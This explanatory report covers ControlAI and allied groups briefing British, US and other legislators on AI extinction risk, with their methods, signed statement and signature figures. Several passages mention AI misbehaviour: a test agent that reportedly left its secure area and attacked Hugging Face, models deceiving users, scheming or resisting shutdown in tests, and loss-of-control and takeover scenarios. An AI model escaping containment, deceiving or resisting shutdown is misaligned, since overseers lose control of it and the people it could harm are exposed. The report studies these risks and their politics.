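# Campaigns that take the risk of human extinction from AI directly to legislators

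## What are legislators being told about AI and extinction, and by whom?

In autumn 2024 ControlAI, a small British non-profit, began asking members of the UK Parliament for meetings to tell them that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who held meetings for ControlAI, recalls that one parliamentarian interrupted halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez concedes that a lawmaker can be fully aware of a danger and still not know what to do next. By February 2026 García Martínez had held more than 150 of these meetings and had learned to bring up practical steps early.

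A handful of groups warn legislators directly that advanced AI could kill everyone, and ControlAI is the most active of them. The groups ask legislators to say this in public, and then to support binding law or an outright ban. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Germany.

### The terms and the argument

The warning concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. A chess program can beat every grandmaster but do nothing else, whereas a superintelligence would also outdo the best people at virology, contract law, programming and persuasion. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a sceptical commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. ControlAI's website instead defines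 superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". This definition describes power rather than thinking ability, and it includes the danger, so a legislator who accepts it has already granted part of the argument.

*Loss of control* is the step between a very capable machine and a catastrophe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it, such as when a system copies itself onto computers around the world and defeats each attempt to shut it down. In the strongest form, takeover, AI systems end up with the power that people now hold. A much milder event in July 2026 suggests how loss of control might start. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent it was testing had got out of a secure area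 and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The agent had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI noticed (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Hugging Face detected and contained the agent, so this was not loss of control in the full sense.

*Extinction risk* is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment, in which nobody intends any harm. A superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips diverts resources from everything else. When people try to stop it, which would mean fewer paper clips, it fights them and wins.

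*Misuse* means that someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. A person with little training might use a chatbot to obtain laboratory instructions for a dangerous pathogen, or a criminal gang might use one to write malicious code. The evidence for this kind of danger is more developed. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

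Campaigners tell legislators that the leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed before 2030. They argue that no one knows how to control such a system, so it could kill everyone, wherever it was built. They therefore want governments to stop everyone from building it.

The campaigners' argument depends mostly on its claim about control, which is also the part that surprises legislators. García Martínez found that parliamentarians had assumed that when AI systems deceive their users or resist shutdown in tests, an engineer must have programmed them to do so. In fact, these behaviors arise without anyone programming them, because developers train a model on examples and rewards and cannot fully predict what it will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place.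 When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under the training conditions. This error is harmless in a video game, but campaigners fear the same error in a system that can out-plan the people trying to correct it.

Experts disagree about whether the argument is sound. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use their capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Some researchers consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others consider it implausible, either because they think AI will never acquire the capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems available when they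 wrote could not pose such a risk, largely because agents failed at long tasks. Their evidence stops before December 2025, and AI agents have improved a lot since then.

### Blunt messages, softer messages and the word "security"

In this report, a *blunt* message names extinction or AI takeover as the main danger, while a *softer* one leads with a more immediate concern, such as misuse, national security, jobs or child safety. ControlAI deliberately chose a blunt message. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, founder Andrea Miotti (2026) describes the group as informing lawmakers "without mincing words". García Martínez recalls that when the group first showed its draft campaign statement to some MPs and parliamentary staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". More than 100 British parliamentarians later signed such a text.

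Warnings about "national security" are harder to classify, because the term is used both for terrorists or hostile states using AI and for AI that is itself the threat. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, signatories of the Canadian version of ControlAI's statement call protection from superintelligence "a national security priority", and the threat they have in mind is a system that escapes human oversight and compromises national security autonomously. A warning is about loss of control if the danger would remain even when every user of the system meant well.

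The two warnings also lead to different policies. A government that worries about terrorists can restrict access to dangerous models, keep advanced chips away from rivals, and continue building AI, but it gains nothing by building AI first if it believes the AI itself is the danger.

In practice politicians combine warnings about superintelligence with calls to develop AI. Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords who publicly leads ControlAI's British campaign, told Ahmed that superintelligence could pose "an existential threat to humanity". In the same interview she complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development, and defined success as heavy investment in British AI together with formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. These aims can be reconciled, since AI for hospitals or laboratories need not be superintelligent, but a minister could invest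 in AI and neglect the security threat.

### From one sentence in 2023 to Paris in 2025

Legislators had heard the extinction warning before ControlAI brought it to them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, used an open letter to call on AI companies to pause their largest experiments and to ask whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. On 16 May a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

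In the exchange that follows in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman answered the question about jobs and described GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that Altman's worst fear was surely not unemployment, and that he had not yet told the senators what it was. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", which could refer to many kinds of harm. A senator had taken Altman's plain written statement about human survival for a remark about the labour market, and Altman did not correct the misreading. One exchange proves little, but this is the sort of misunderstanding that blunt campaigners have in mind when they insist on spelling out the danger.

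Two weeks later Altman signed a clearer statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Campaigners have relied on the statement ever since because it lets them quote the companies' own leaders against them. It is limited as evidence because the signatories agreed that the risk deserves priority but gave no probability and did not ask for a ban on anything.

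In July 2023 Blumenthal, the chair of the same Senate subcommittee, opened a second hearing by speaking of "potentially even human extinction". The witnesses differed in much the same way as campaigners do now. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, divided the risks into short, medium and long term. He classed threats to humanity from autonomous AI as long-term, but focused his opening remarks on the medium-term risks, especially the use of AI to make biological weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked how humans could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. One senator told the witnesses that a pause in AI development would not happen because the companies were in a gold rush.

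Face-to-face lobbying on the subject also began in those months. *Yanni Kyriacos's Shortform* quotes an advocate named Akash, who had 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff in May and June 2023. That November, the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and warned there of "serious, even catastrophic harm".

Policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit of February 2025, according to a Brookings commentary. Brookings thought they were right to do so, because money and expertise were scarce, nearer harms were more pressing, and AI with general intelligence was a distant prospect. It agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving a superintelligent system safe goals, and that building one before someone does would be extremely risky. It disagreed with the campaigners mostly about timing. In July 2025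 it wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. AI progress has since made that judgement, and much of the case for waiting, out of date.

### The groups

ControlAI's *About Us* describes it as a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of non-profit that may lobby without the limits American law places on charities. Besides briefing legislators, it drafts bills, makes videos and supplies journalists with material. Its aim has become more explicit. The British statement calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, whereas *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for prohibition now. The staff is small. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026)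 is the account of Samuel, a former AI safety scientist who runs the Canadian campaign and has personally briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers.

The other groups do less of this door-to-door work:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, California, spent many years on the theory of how to control AI smarter than its makers before it turned to public argument. Its head, Malo Bourgon, has testified at hearings in the Canadian Parliament.
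- The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, mostly works through open letters and prominent scientists. Two of its leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, testified in Canada as well.
- PauseAI is a volunteer movement whose local chapters press their own representatives for a halt to the most advanced AI development.
- Torchbearer Community trains ordinary citizens to meet legislators about extinction risk.

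*Cheat Sheet*, a set of notes for citizens preparing to meet a legislator, cites an estimated 10 to 25 per cent chance of "civilizational catastrophe", attributed to the head of Anthropic, and a poll in which 97 per cent of Americans agreed that AI needs rules. Neither figure is about extinction, since a catastrophe for civilisation could leave billions of people alive, and a person can want rules for AI because of fraud or deepfakes.

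Little public information is available about the campaigns' funding, and all of it concerns ControlAI. The German parliament's lobby register lists donations as the group's main source of funds for February to December 2025. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names one backer, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, had already called Tallinn the technology investor who had arguably done the most to address the threat from AI.

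Campaigners are no longer the only people warning legislators that AI could cause human extinction. In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that the British Parliament had invited Jacob Coxon, who used to work at Anthropic, to give evidence.

### What an ordinary legislator can do

Most of the people who receive these briefings hold no government office, but they can still act on them. At Westminster, a backbencher (a member who is neither a minister nor a party spokesperson) can speak in debates, put questions that ministers must reply to, sit on a committee that takes evidence, and propose amendments to government bills. Supporters of ControlAI's campaign have used several of these powers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis favourable to the group, lists two debates in the House of Lords and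 a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March 2026.

A backbencher can also introduce a private member's bill, as the Labour MP Alex Sobel did with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, as Pinsent Masons points out in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government controls most of the timetable in the House of Commons and normally has a majority there, so a bill that ministers oppose fails. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Peers have even less power than backbench MPs, since the Lords can delay most bills but cannot block them for good. About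 a fifth of García Martínez's sample sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, whose members have no vote at Westminster.

Members of the US Congress are more separate from the executive and have more power of their own. The president and cabinet do not sit in Congress, so there is no regular question time, but committees can summon witnesses, as Blumenthal's did, and Congress can override a presidential veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any member may introduce a bill on any subject. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the term more broadly than Bostrom does. It includes any system that matches humans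 across a broad range of tasks or could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

To pass, a bill usually needs a committee chair willing to take it up, party leaders willing to schedule a vote, and, in the Senate, 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The Sanders–Casar bill had no cosponsors as the November 2026 elections approached, and the trade outlet Forkast judged it more a statement of its sponsors' position than a near-term threat to anyone's operations.

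## How does a campaign brief a legislator and ask for support?

ControlAI first asks legislators to add their names to a short statement, and only afterwards asks the same people for speeches, amendments and bills. Sanders and Casar, by contrast, announced their bill before they had found cosponsors.

ControlAI sets out this method in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. The first step is to design policies that would prevent superintelligence, and the second is to inform "every relevant person in the democratic process" and persuade each of them to take a position. The policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, licences for advanced AI work, and a requirement that companies show, before they run a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. The relevant people include civil servants and journalists as well as legislators, and ControlAI invites any citizen or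 organisation to carry out the plan independently. Akash held dozens of meetings with congressional staff in 2023, so ControlAI overstates its case when it writes that no one had genuinely tried this before. ControlAI went further by approaching every legislator, putting the same request to each, and publishing the names of those who agreed.

lgonza, who co-wrote *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, divides the second step into five stages: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare this to a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many people move from each stage to the next. ControlAI at first counted signatures, and later also counted public declarations, such as speeches or newspaper articles, by legislators it had already briefed. A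 declaration counts only if it refers to extinction from AI or to preventing superintelligence, so a speech about AI and jobs does not count. The British count was 21 in April 2026.

The number of names can rise for a year while government policy stays the same, and a legislator who speaks after a briefing might have spoken anyway. Miotti and colleagues are therefore overconfident in thinking that even a new graduate can take charge of such a number and make it rise with no danger of self-deception about progress.

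### One meeting, from the first email to the second request

This section uses the example of an imaginary backbench MP with four staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems. The steps come from García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which covers her meetings up to May 2025, and from the sequel she wrote in early 2026 after more than 140 briefings.

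The first email comes from a group the MP has never heard of. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, but this was slow, and when she wrote to the others, more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When the MP does not reply, García Martínez keeps writing, because she thinks getting an answer depends largely on whose message is at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She reports that nobody has been angry with her for this and that some people have thanked her. The MP eventually offers her a 45-minute meeting.

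Before the meeting, García Martínez looks up the MP's speeches in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. She brings a colleague. When the MP offers to fetch coffee, they accept, even though the queue is long. García Martínez once refused out of nerves, and her colleague told her afterwards that visitors who rush through their talking points look as if they want to sell something and leave. She and her colleague ask what the MP thinks about AI. The MP once had ChatGPT draft a speech, was surprised by how good it was, and has hardly thought about the subject since.

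García Martínez opens by showing the MP the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its list of signatories, and explains who Hinton and Bengio are. If she began by claiming that AI could cause human extinction, the MP would ask how, and she would have to prove it with no more authority than any other stranger from a small non-profit. Some MPs remark that even Bill Gates signed the statement. She admits that she was also surprised to see the heads of the AI companies on the list and wondered what was worrying them, and by then the MP usually wants to know too.

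She explains the technology only after this. Her key phrase is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that a neural network picks up its abilities from data, whereas engineers write ordinary software line by line. As an example, she describes an experiment in which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, found leading models capable of scheming. She brings an article about it from *The Times*, and parliamentarians often ask to keep the articles she brings.

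The MP objects that if a company were building something so dangerous, its board would stop it. García Martínez, who has heard this before, asks whether boards always prevent harm. She points out that a bridge, a new medicine or an aircraft must meet safety standards before the public uses it, and asks why AI should be different. The MP may not notice that requiring proof of safety first would, for now, amount to a ban on superintelligence. Engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, but there is no agreed test for whether a superintelligence is safe.

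At the end of the briefing, the campaigners ask the MP to support the campaign statement, which mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation. If the MP agrees, ControlAI adds the name to its public list of supporters. García Martínez also asks which colleagues might want a briefing, and requests an introduction if she has trouble reaching them. Some months later the campaigners return and ask for something harder, such as a question to a minister, a speech or an amendment. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the group's bill, went through all these stages. He was already a supporter when he drafted the cross-party amendment of March 2026 with ControlAI's input.

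### What García Martínez learned about legislators

In her first account, García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for simple tasks. Their staff knew slightly more, though one told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. She blames this limited knowledge on a lack of time. An MP typically has three to five staff, members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none, so there is rarely anyone in the office who can spend a week reading about AI. Several people told her that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that they were glad to hear from someone about the risks.

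Before García Martínez can explain loss of control, she has to correct the belief that engineers program AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown. People who believe this will naturally conclude that the engineers should remove the behaviour. Other listeners assumed that a machine must be conscious or evil to scheme. She answers that it only has to work out that its developer's intended strategy is not the best one for its own long-term goals. She tries to avoid terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems", and she leaves out most of the technical detail, because legislators who sign will have to justify the decision to constituents and colleagues. As she puts it, they cannot just say, "It was a compelling pitch from nice people."

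Some legislators suspect that company bosses talk about extinction to attract investors. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but it does not show that the people who gave up the money are right about AI.

She had expected meetings with Conservative and Labour members to feel different, but on the whole they did not. It mattered more whether someone had studied computer science, had worked on a related law, cared about another problem that requires international cooperation, such as climate change, or had a child in the technology industry. Seniority also sometimes mattered more than party. She told readers on the forum LessWrong, where she posts as leticiagarcia (2025), that she presented the same problem, policies and request to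 everyone, with one adjustment. Labour had promised to put voluntary safety commitments into law, so she asked Labour members to keep that promise and Conservatives to press the government to keep it. These are her impressions, without a breakdown by party, and they cover only people who agreed to meet her, so they would not reveal whether one party's members had mostly ignored her emails.

García Martínez now mentions next steps early, because a legislator can take up a poor bus service with the council or the operator but has no obvious way to act against superintelligence. Her policy proposals in 2025 were detailed. She wanted an independent regulator with the power to prohibit superintelligence, and a licence for anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By early 2026 she was talking more directly about prohibition. She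 advises campaigners to decide beforehand which parts of a policy they cannot give up. Someone who wants a price on carbon, for instance, may be able to accept either a tax or a trading scheme, and will find more allies by saying so.

British parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so it is hard to know whether a briefing has worked. García Martínez gives little weight to compliments and looks for actions that require something of the legislator, such as a signature, an introduction to a colleague, or an offer to sponsor an event in Parliament. She also notices when people take notes, though she does not try to read them. She tests new arguments on staffers, who ask more questions than their bosses and are franker about what they have not understood. About a third of the legislators in her first account signed, and she treats this as the most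 important sign that the welcome was genuine. But by the same standard, the later stages of the funnel deserve more weight than the signatures, because a signature requires much less of a legislator than an amendment that annoys the party whips.

When people criticise her message, García Martínez considers how many of them there are and how much she cares about the part they are criticising. She will drop a minor example on thin evidence, but she wants much more before dropping the word "extinction", so she kept it despite the early warnings. She suggests keeping about 80 per cent of a pitch fixed and experimenting with the rest. This protects a new campaign from overreacting to its first few critics, but it also makes the central message very hard to change, particularly as the legislators who dislike it most are the least likely to accept a meeting and explain why.

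### Why the names are public

ControlAI asks the legislators it briefs for a public signature because it thinks that some may privately worry about superintelligence but stay silent for fear of looking foolish, waiting for someone else to go first. If everyone waits, each of them sees a silent Parliament and concludes that nobody else is worried. The signatures are meant to create common knowledge, which Miotti explains as making sure that "people know that other people know about this risk".

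Suppose five MPs are worried. The first is willing to speak alone, the second will speak once one colleague has done so, the third needs two colleagues, the fourth three and the fifth four. All five end up speaking. Without the first MP, the second waits, so the third waits too, and none of the remaining four speaks, although they are as worried as before. On this theory, the first few names are the hardest to get and by far the most valuable, and private reassurance achieves little because colleagues cannot see it.

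García Martínez writes that the British campaign's first supporter took the most work. Between about 10 and 40 or 50 supporters, the list grew in step with the number of briefings. After that, she writes, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and interest spread among parliamentarians. Miotti expects the same effect between countries, since campaigners in Canada and Germany could start by pointing to dozens of British supporters.

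ControlAI's leaders also offer a simpler explanation. Alfour, who devised the Direct Institutional Plan, writes in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that most policymakers have just never heard of superintelligence or the danger of extinction. Miotti and colleagues call lack of awareness the main bottleneck, and report that most of the legislators they met did not know the 2023 statement existed. García Martínez's figures on familiarity also support this explanation. People cannot hide a worry about something they have never heard of. Although the two explanations lead to different expectations, both can be true if the briefing creates the worry and the list of names then makes it safe to admit.

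If legislators hold back because they fear going first, the share of briefed legislators who sign should rise as the list gets longer, even if the briefing stays the same. MPs should be more likely to sign when close colleagues in their own party already have. Some who refused in the first months should come back later without having heard any new argument, and far more legislators should express worry in an anonymous survey than have done so publicly. If legislators hold back only because they don't know about the risk, signatures should rise in proportion to briefings, whether or not the campaigner shows the list of supporters. If news about AI is what prompts legislators to speak up, those whom no campaigner has met should start to do so at about the same time, including in countries that have no campaign.

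The available evidence fits the theory only in part. The share who signed after a briefing rose from about one in three to about one in two, as the theory predicts. But Miotti also says that staff improve the briefing every week, and AI was in the news far more by 2026, so either could also explain the rise. lgonza mentions some politicians who signed without a meeting, which one would expect if existing signatures attract new ones. However, the pace of signing slowed. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after systematic briefings began, and had 125 in early May 2026, so it went from roughly eight new names a month to about five. Staff were by then spending time on harder requests, which may explain some of the slowdown, and García Martínez's claim that the message was spreading "faster and faster" may still hold for speeches and debates.

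ControlAI could easily test whether the timing of the list of parliamentary supporters matters by showing it before the ask in a randomly chosen half of its briefings and after the ask in the other half.

### Messages from constituents

ControlAI also reaches legislators through their voters. Its website has a tool for writing to one's own representatives, and its *How to Help* offers a template email and advises people to explain the risk, propose policies and demand that the government put them into law. Andrea Miotti counted more than 160,000 messages to British and American legislators by January 2026, and the total passed 200,000 that spring, mostly in the United States. About 30,000 people sent them, an average of between six and seven messages each. When ControlAI emails its 180,000 subscribers to ask them to write, about 2 per cent do.

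In Britain, emails from subscribers have had a small direct effect. According to lgonza, subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and these alone brought in an estimated five to ten signatories. That is at least 1,000 emails per signatory, whereas staff gained one from every two or three briefings. The comparison is a little unfair because the emails take hardly any staff time and, in García Martínez's view, made MPs more aware of the issue and readier to engage. But most were sent in the second half of 2025 or later, so they cannot explain the support ControlAI won before then.

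One LessWrong reader, replying to leticiagarcia, doubted that briefings could work without this kind of pressure, arguing that legislators are too stretched to justify spending time on AI unless constituents demand it. The British signatures show that many legislators will sign a statement when few voters have asked them to, but not whether they will spend months pushing a bill that ministers oppose. The Big Ask, the Friends of the Earth campaign that led to Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, about 20 times the number of emails ControlAI's British subscribers have sent.

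### Volunteers in the room

Some citizens hold the meetings themselves. Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes a team* traces the organisation to 2025, when Gabriel Alfour and Connor Leahy, who now leads ControlAI's American work, called for a citizens' group because they thought legislators needed to hear from ordinary people as well as technical experts. The group trains volunteers with no advocacy experience to use the Direct Institutional Plan. It also offers tools for tracking who has contacted which representative, and has been setting up a network in Massachusetts with seven lawmaker offices. Nobody has yet shown how well the training works, but lgonza, a member, promises an assessment in a later article.

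*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) contains a volunteer's two documents for meetings with congressional offices in Washington. The first is a four-page briefing to leave with the office. It covers who is worried, how fast AI is improving, how AI systems have already misbehaved, and what the government could do under its existing national security powers. The second, the *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, is a single page for the volunteer's own use. It divides a 30-minute meeting into two minutes for thanks and introductions, five on the experts who are concerned, seven on how AI works, eight on solutions, and eight for questions and asking for support. Much of the advice comes directly from García Martínez, such as showing the list of signatories, avoiding jargon, and accepting coffee when it is offered.

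The page also shows how a careful briefing can lose accuracy when someone else condenses it. It describes García Martínez's meetings as congressional briefings, but they were with British parliamentarians and their staff. Advice that works on a peer with no researcher may not work on a Senate aide who covers technology full time. García Martínez also quotes a podcast in which Dario Amodei guessed that "maybe" people understood 3 per cent of how AI systems work. The cheat sheet states as fact that the systems' creators understand 3 per cent.

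The suggested reply to "experts disagree" is worse. Volunteers are told to say that experts disagree only about how large the danger is and how soon it will come, and that even the lowest estimate is 10 per cent. This is false, because some researchers consider human extinction from AI implausible, as Bengio and colleagues report. An aide who knows this will have reason to doubt everything else the volunteer says. García Martínez's own advice for such moments is to admit the limits of what one knows.

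The requests differ too. García Martínez wanted only a name on a statement from a first meeting. The cheat sheet has three requests: a briefing, including a classified one from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence; a prohibition on superintelligence under national security powers; and an international treaty, which a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would enforce through the supply of advanced chips. A congressional office can arrange a briefing within weeks but cannot deliver the prohibition or the treaty by itself. A busy aide may agree to the briefing and consider the matter closed.

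## What did British parliamentarians sign, and how strong a result is it?

García Martínez asks legislators to sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which is three short paragraphs long. The first cites Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies as saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The second praises specialised AI, for example in science and medicine, and adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third urges Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". To sign, a legislator sends ControlAI a quick email and agrees to have their name and face on its website.

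By 5 May 2026, 125 British legislators had signed. This is a good result for a campaign that started with no contacts in Parliament and a subject few members had heard of. It is weaker than ControlAI makes it sound, because legislators can sign while doubting the extinction risk altogether, and the briefings account for only some of the signatures.

### What the text commits a signatory to

The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said. An MP who finds the idea absurd could truthfully sign it, since the scientists and company heads did say this in 2023. Few people would sign a warning they thought ridiculous, so a signature does suggest some sympathy. But if a radio presenter asks an MP whether she really believes AI will kill everyone, the MP can reply that she was only pointing out what Nobel Prize winners have said, and that she wants the government to keep its word.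 If the text had read "AI could cause human extinction", she would have to defend the claim or disown her signature.

García Martínez presents this wording as modesty. She writes that she does not know more than the leading experts and does not want to change their message.

On security, the signatories make a surprisingly strong claim in their own voice. They assert that superintelligence "would" compromise security, rather than that it "could", and they make no exception for systems that an ally builds or that engineers have tested carefully. A researcher who thinks people can make superintelligence safe ought to refuse to sign. However, the text neither defines superintelligence nor explains how it would compromise security. An MP who fears that China will build it first can therefore sign alongside one who fears that nobody could control it, although the two would want very different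 policies.

The request at the end is mild, since it only holds Labour to an existing promise. The text mentions no regulator, licence, penalty or prohibition, and a law that merely required companies to run safety tests and publish the results would arguably satisfy it. The request also implies that Britain can deal with the risks by legislating at home, whereas ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, warns of extinction wherever superintelligence is built. The request was still unmet in October 2026, when *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

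The British statement uses blunt language but makes a moderate request. The later German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also attributes the extinction warning to experts, but its signatories ask for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

People describe the British text in very different ways. In December 2025, the headline of Hersey's *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (2025) presented it as a call to prevent extinction, while City AM led with the complaint that ministers were letting the technology race ahead unchecked. In July 2026, Ahmed described the same supporters as wanting the government to recognise a security threat. All three descriptions have some basis in the text. ControlAI's own descriptions also vary. In the group's impact report, Andrea Miotti accurately wrote of lawmakers "recognizing superintelligence as a national security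 threat". But when Lord Goldsmith signed, ControlAI (2025) announced on social media that he was "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI", although the statement does not say that he acknowledges it.

Some signatories do hold that view and go much further than the text. Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition on superintelligence, because it "could extinguish humanity". According to City AM, Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry), the former AI minister, has called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, including tests and off switches. Under his plan, companies would go on building such models, whereas Browne wants to stop them from building superintelligence at all.

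It is hard to say how many of the 125 agree with Browne. By April 2026, ControlAI had counted 21 public declarations about extinction or preventing superintelligence, so at most about one in six signatories had said anything of the kind in their own words. The number may be larger now, since Stan reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a ban.

Some staffers and MPs predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez does not say how many made this prediction, but admits that she sometimes thought they would be right. They were wrong, but the text attributes the word to Nobel Prize winners rather than to the MPs who signed it. ControlAI did not try a version in which MPs used the word themselves, so nobody knows how many would have signed one.

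### Who signed, and when

Campaigners give different dates for the start of the campaign. García Martínez writes that she and her colleagues began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024, and that they worked systematically from November. ControlAI uses November on the page about its British work, while Andrea Miotti and lgonza count from December. The choice affects how fast the campaign looks. Over lgonza's figure of 16 months, 125 names is about 94 a year, but counting from September gives 20 months and 75 a year.

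The list of supporters grew fastest in late 2025. ControlAI announced more than 85 on 3 November, reached 90 with Goldsmith eight days later, and passed 100 by 9 December. The next 25 took another five months. Then the list almost stopped growing. Ahmed reported "more than 125" at the end of July, and ControlAI's home page still had "over 125" in August. Harder requests were taking up staff time, but the campaign may also have been running out of willing legislators. Monthly briefing figures would help show whether it was, but ControlAI has not published any.

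lgonza counts 93 signatories at Westminster, almost equally divided between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's public list was slightly shorter in mid-May 2026. It had 121 entries, including the Labour MP Kim Johnson twice, so it named 120 people. The five missing names must all belong to MPs or peers, because the list has the full 32 devolved members.

| Legislature | Signatories on the list | Members | Share |
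|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | 44 | about 800 | about 5.5% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12.4% |
| Senedd (Welsh Parliament) | 9 | 60 | 15% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 7.8% |

Support is strongest in the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, whose members cannot vote on a British AI bill. Many of those supporters may also have left office since lgonza's count, because Scotland and Wales were due to elect new parliaments two days later, on 7 May 2026. The Senedd was also due to grow from 60 seats to 96. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 25 Scottish and Welsh signatories kept their seats.

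The 125 signatories are about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,730 members of the five legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* gives 8.9 per cent, which would require a total of about 1,400. That is close to the size of the two Westminster chambers alone, so lgonza and a co-author seem to have counted the devolved signatories but left the devolved legislatures out of the total.

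ControlAI's support is cross-party, as it says, but varies widely by party. Of the 44 MPs on the list, 25 won their seats for Labour in 2024, five for the Scottish National Party, four each for the Greens and Plaid Cymru, three for the Conservatives, and one each for the Liberal Democrats, the Alliance Party and the Social Democratic and Labour Party. Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 has signed, compared with three of the 121 Conservatives and one of the 72 Liberal Democrats. More Conservatives have signed in the Lords, including Earl Howe and Baroness Evans, a former leader of the House.

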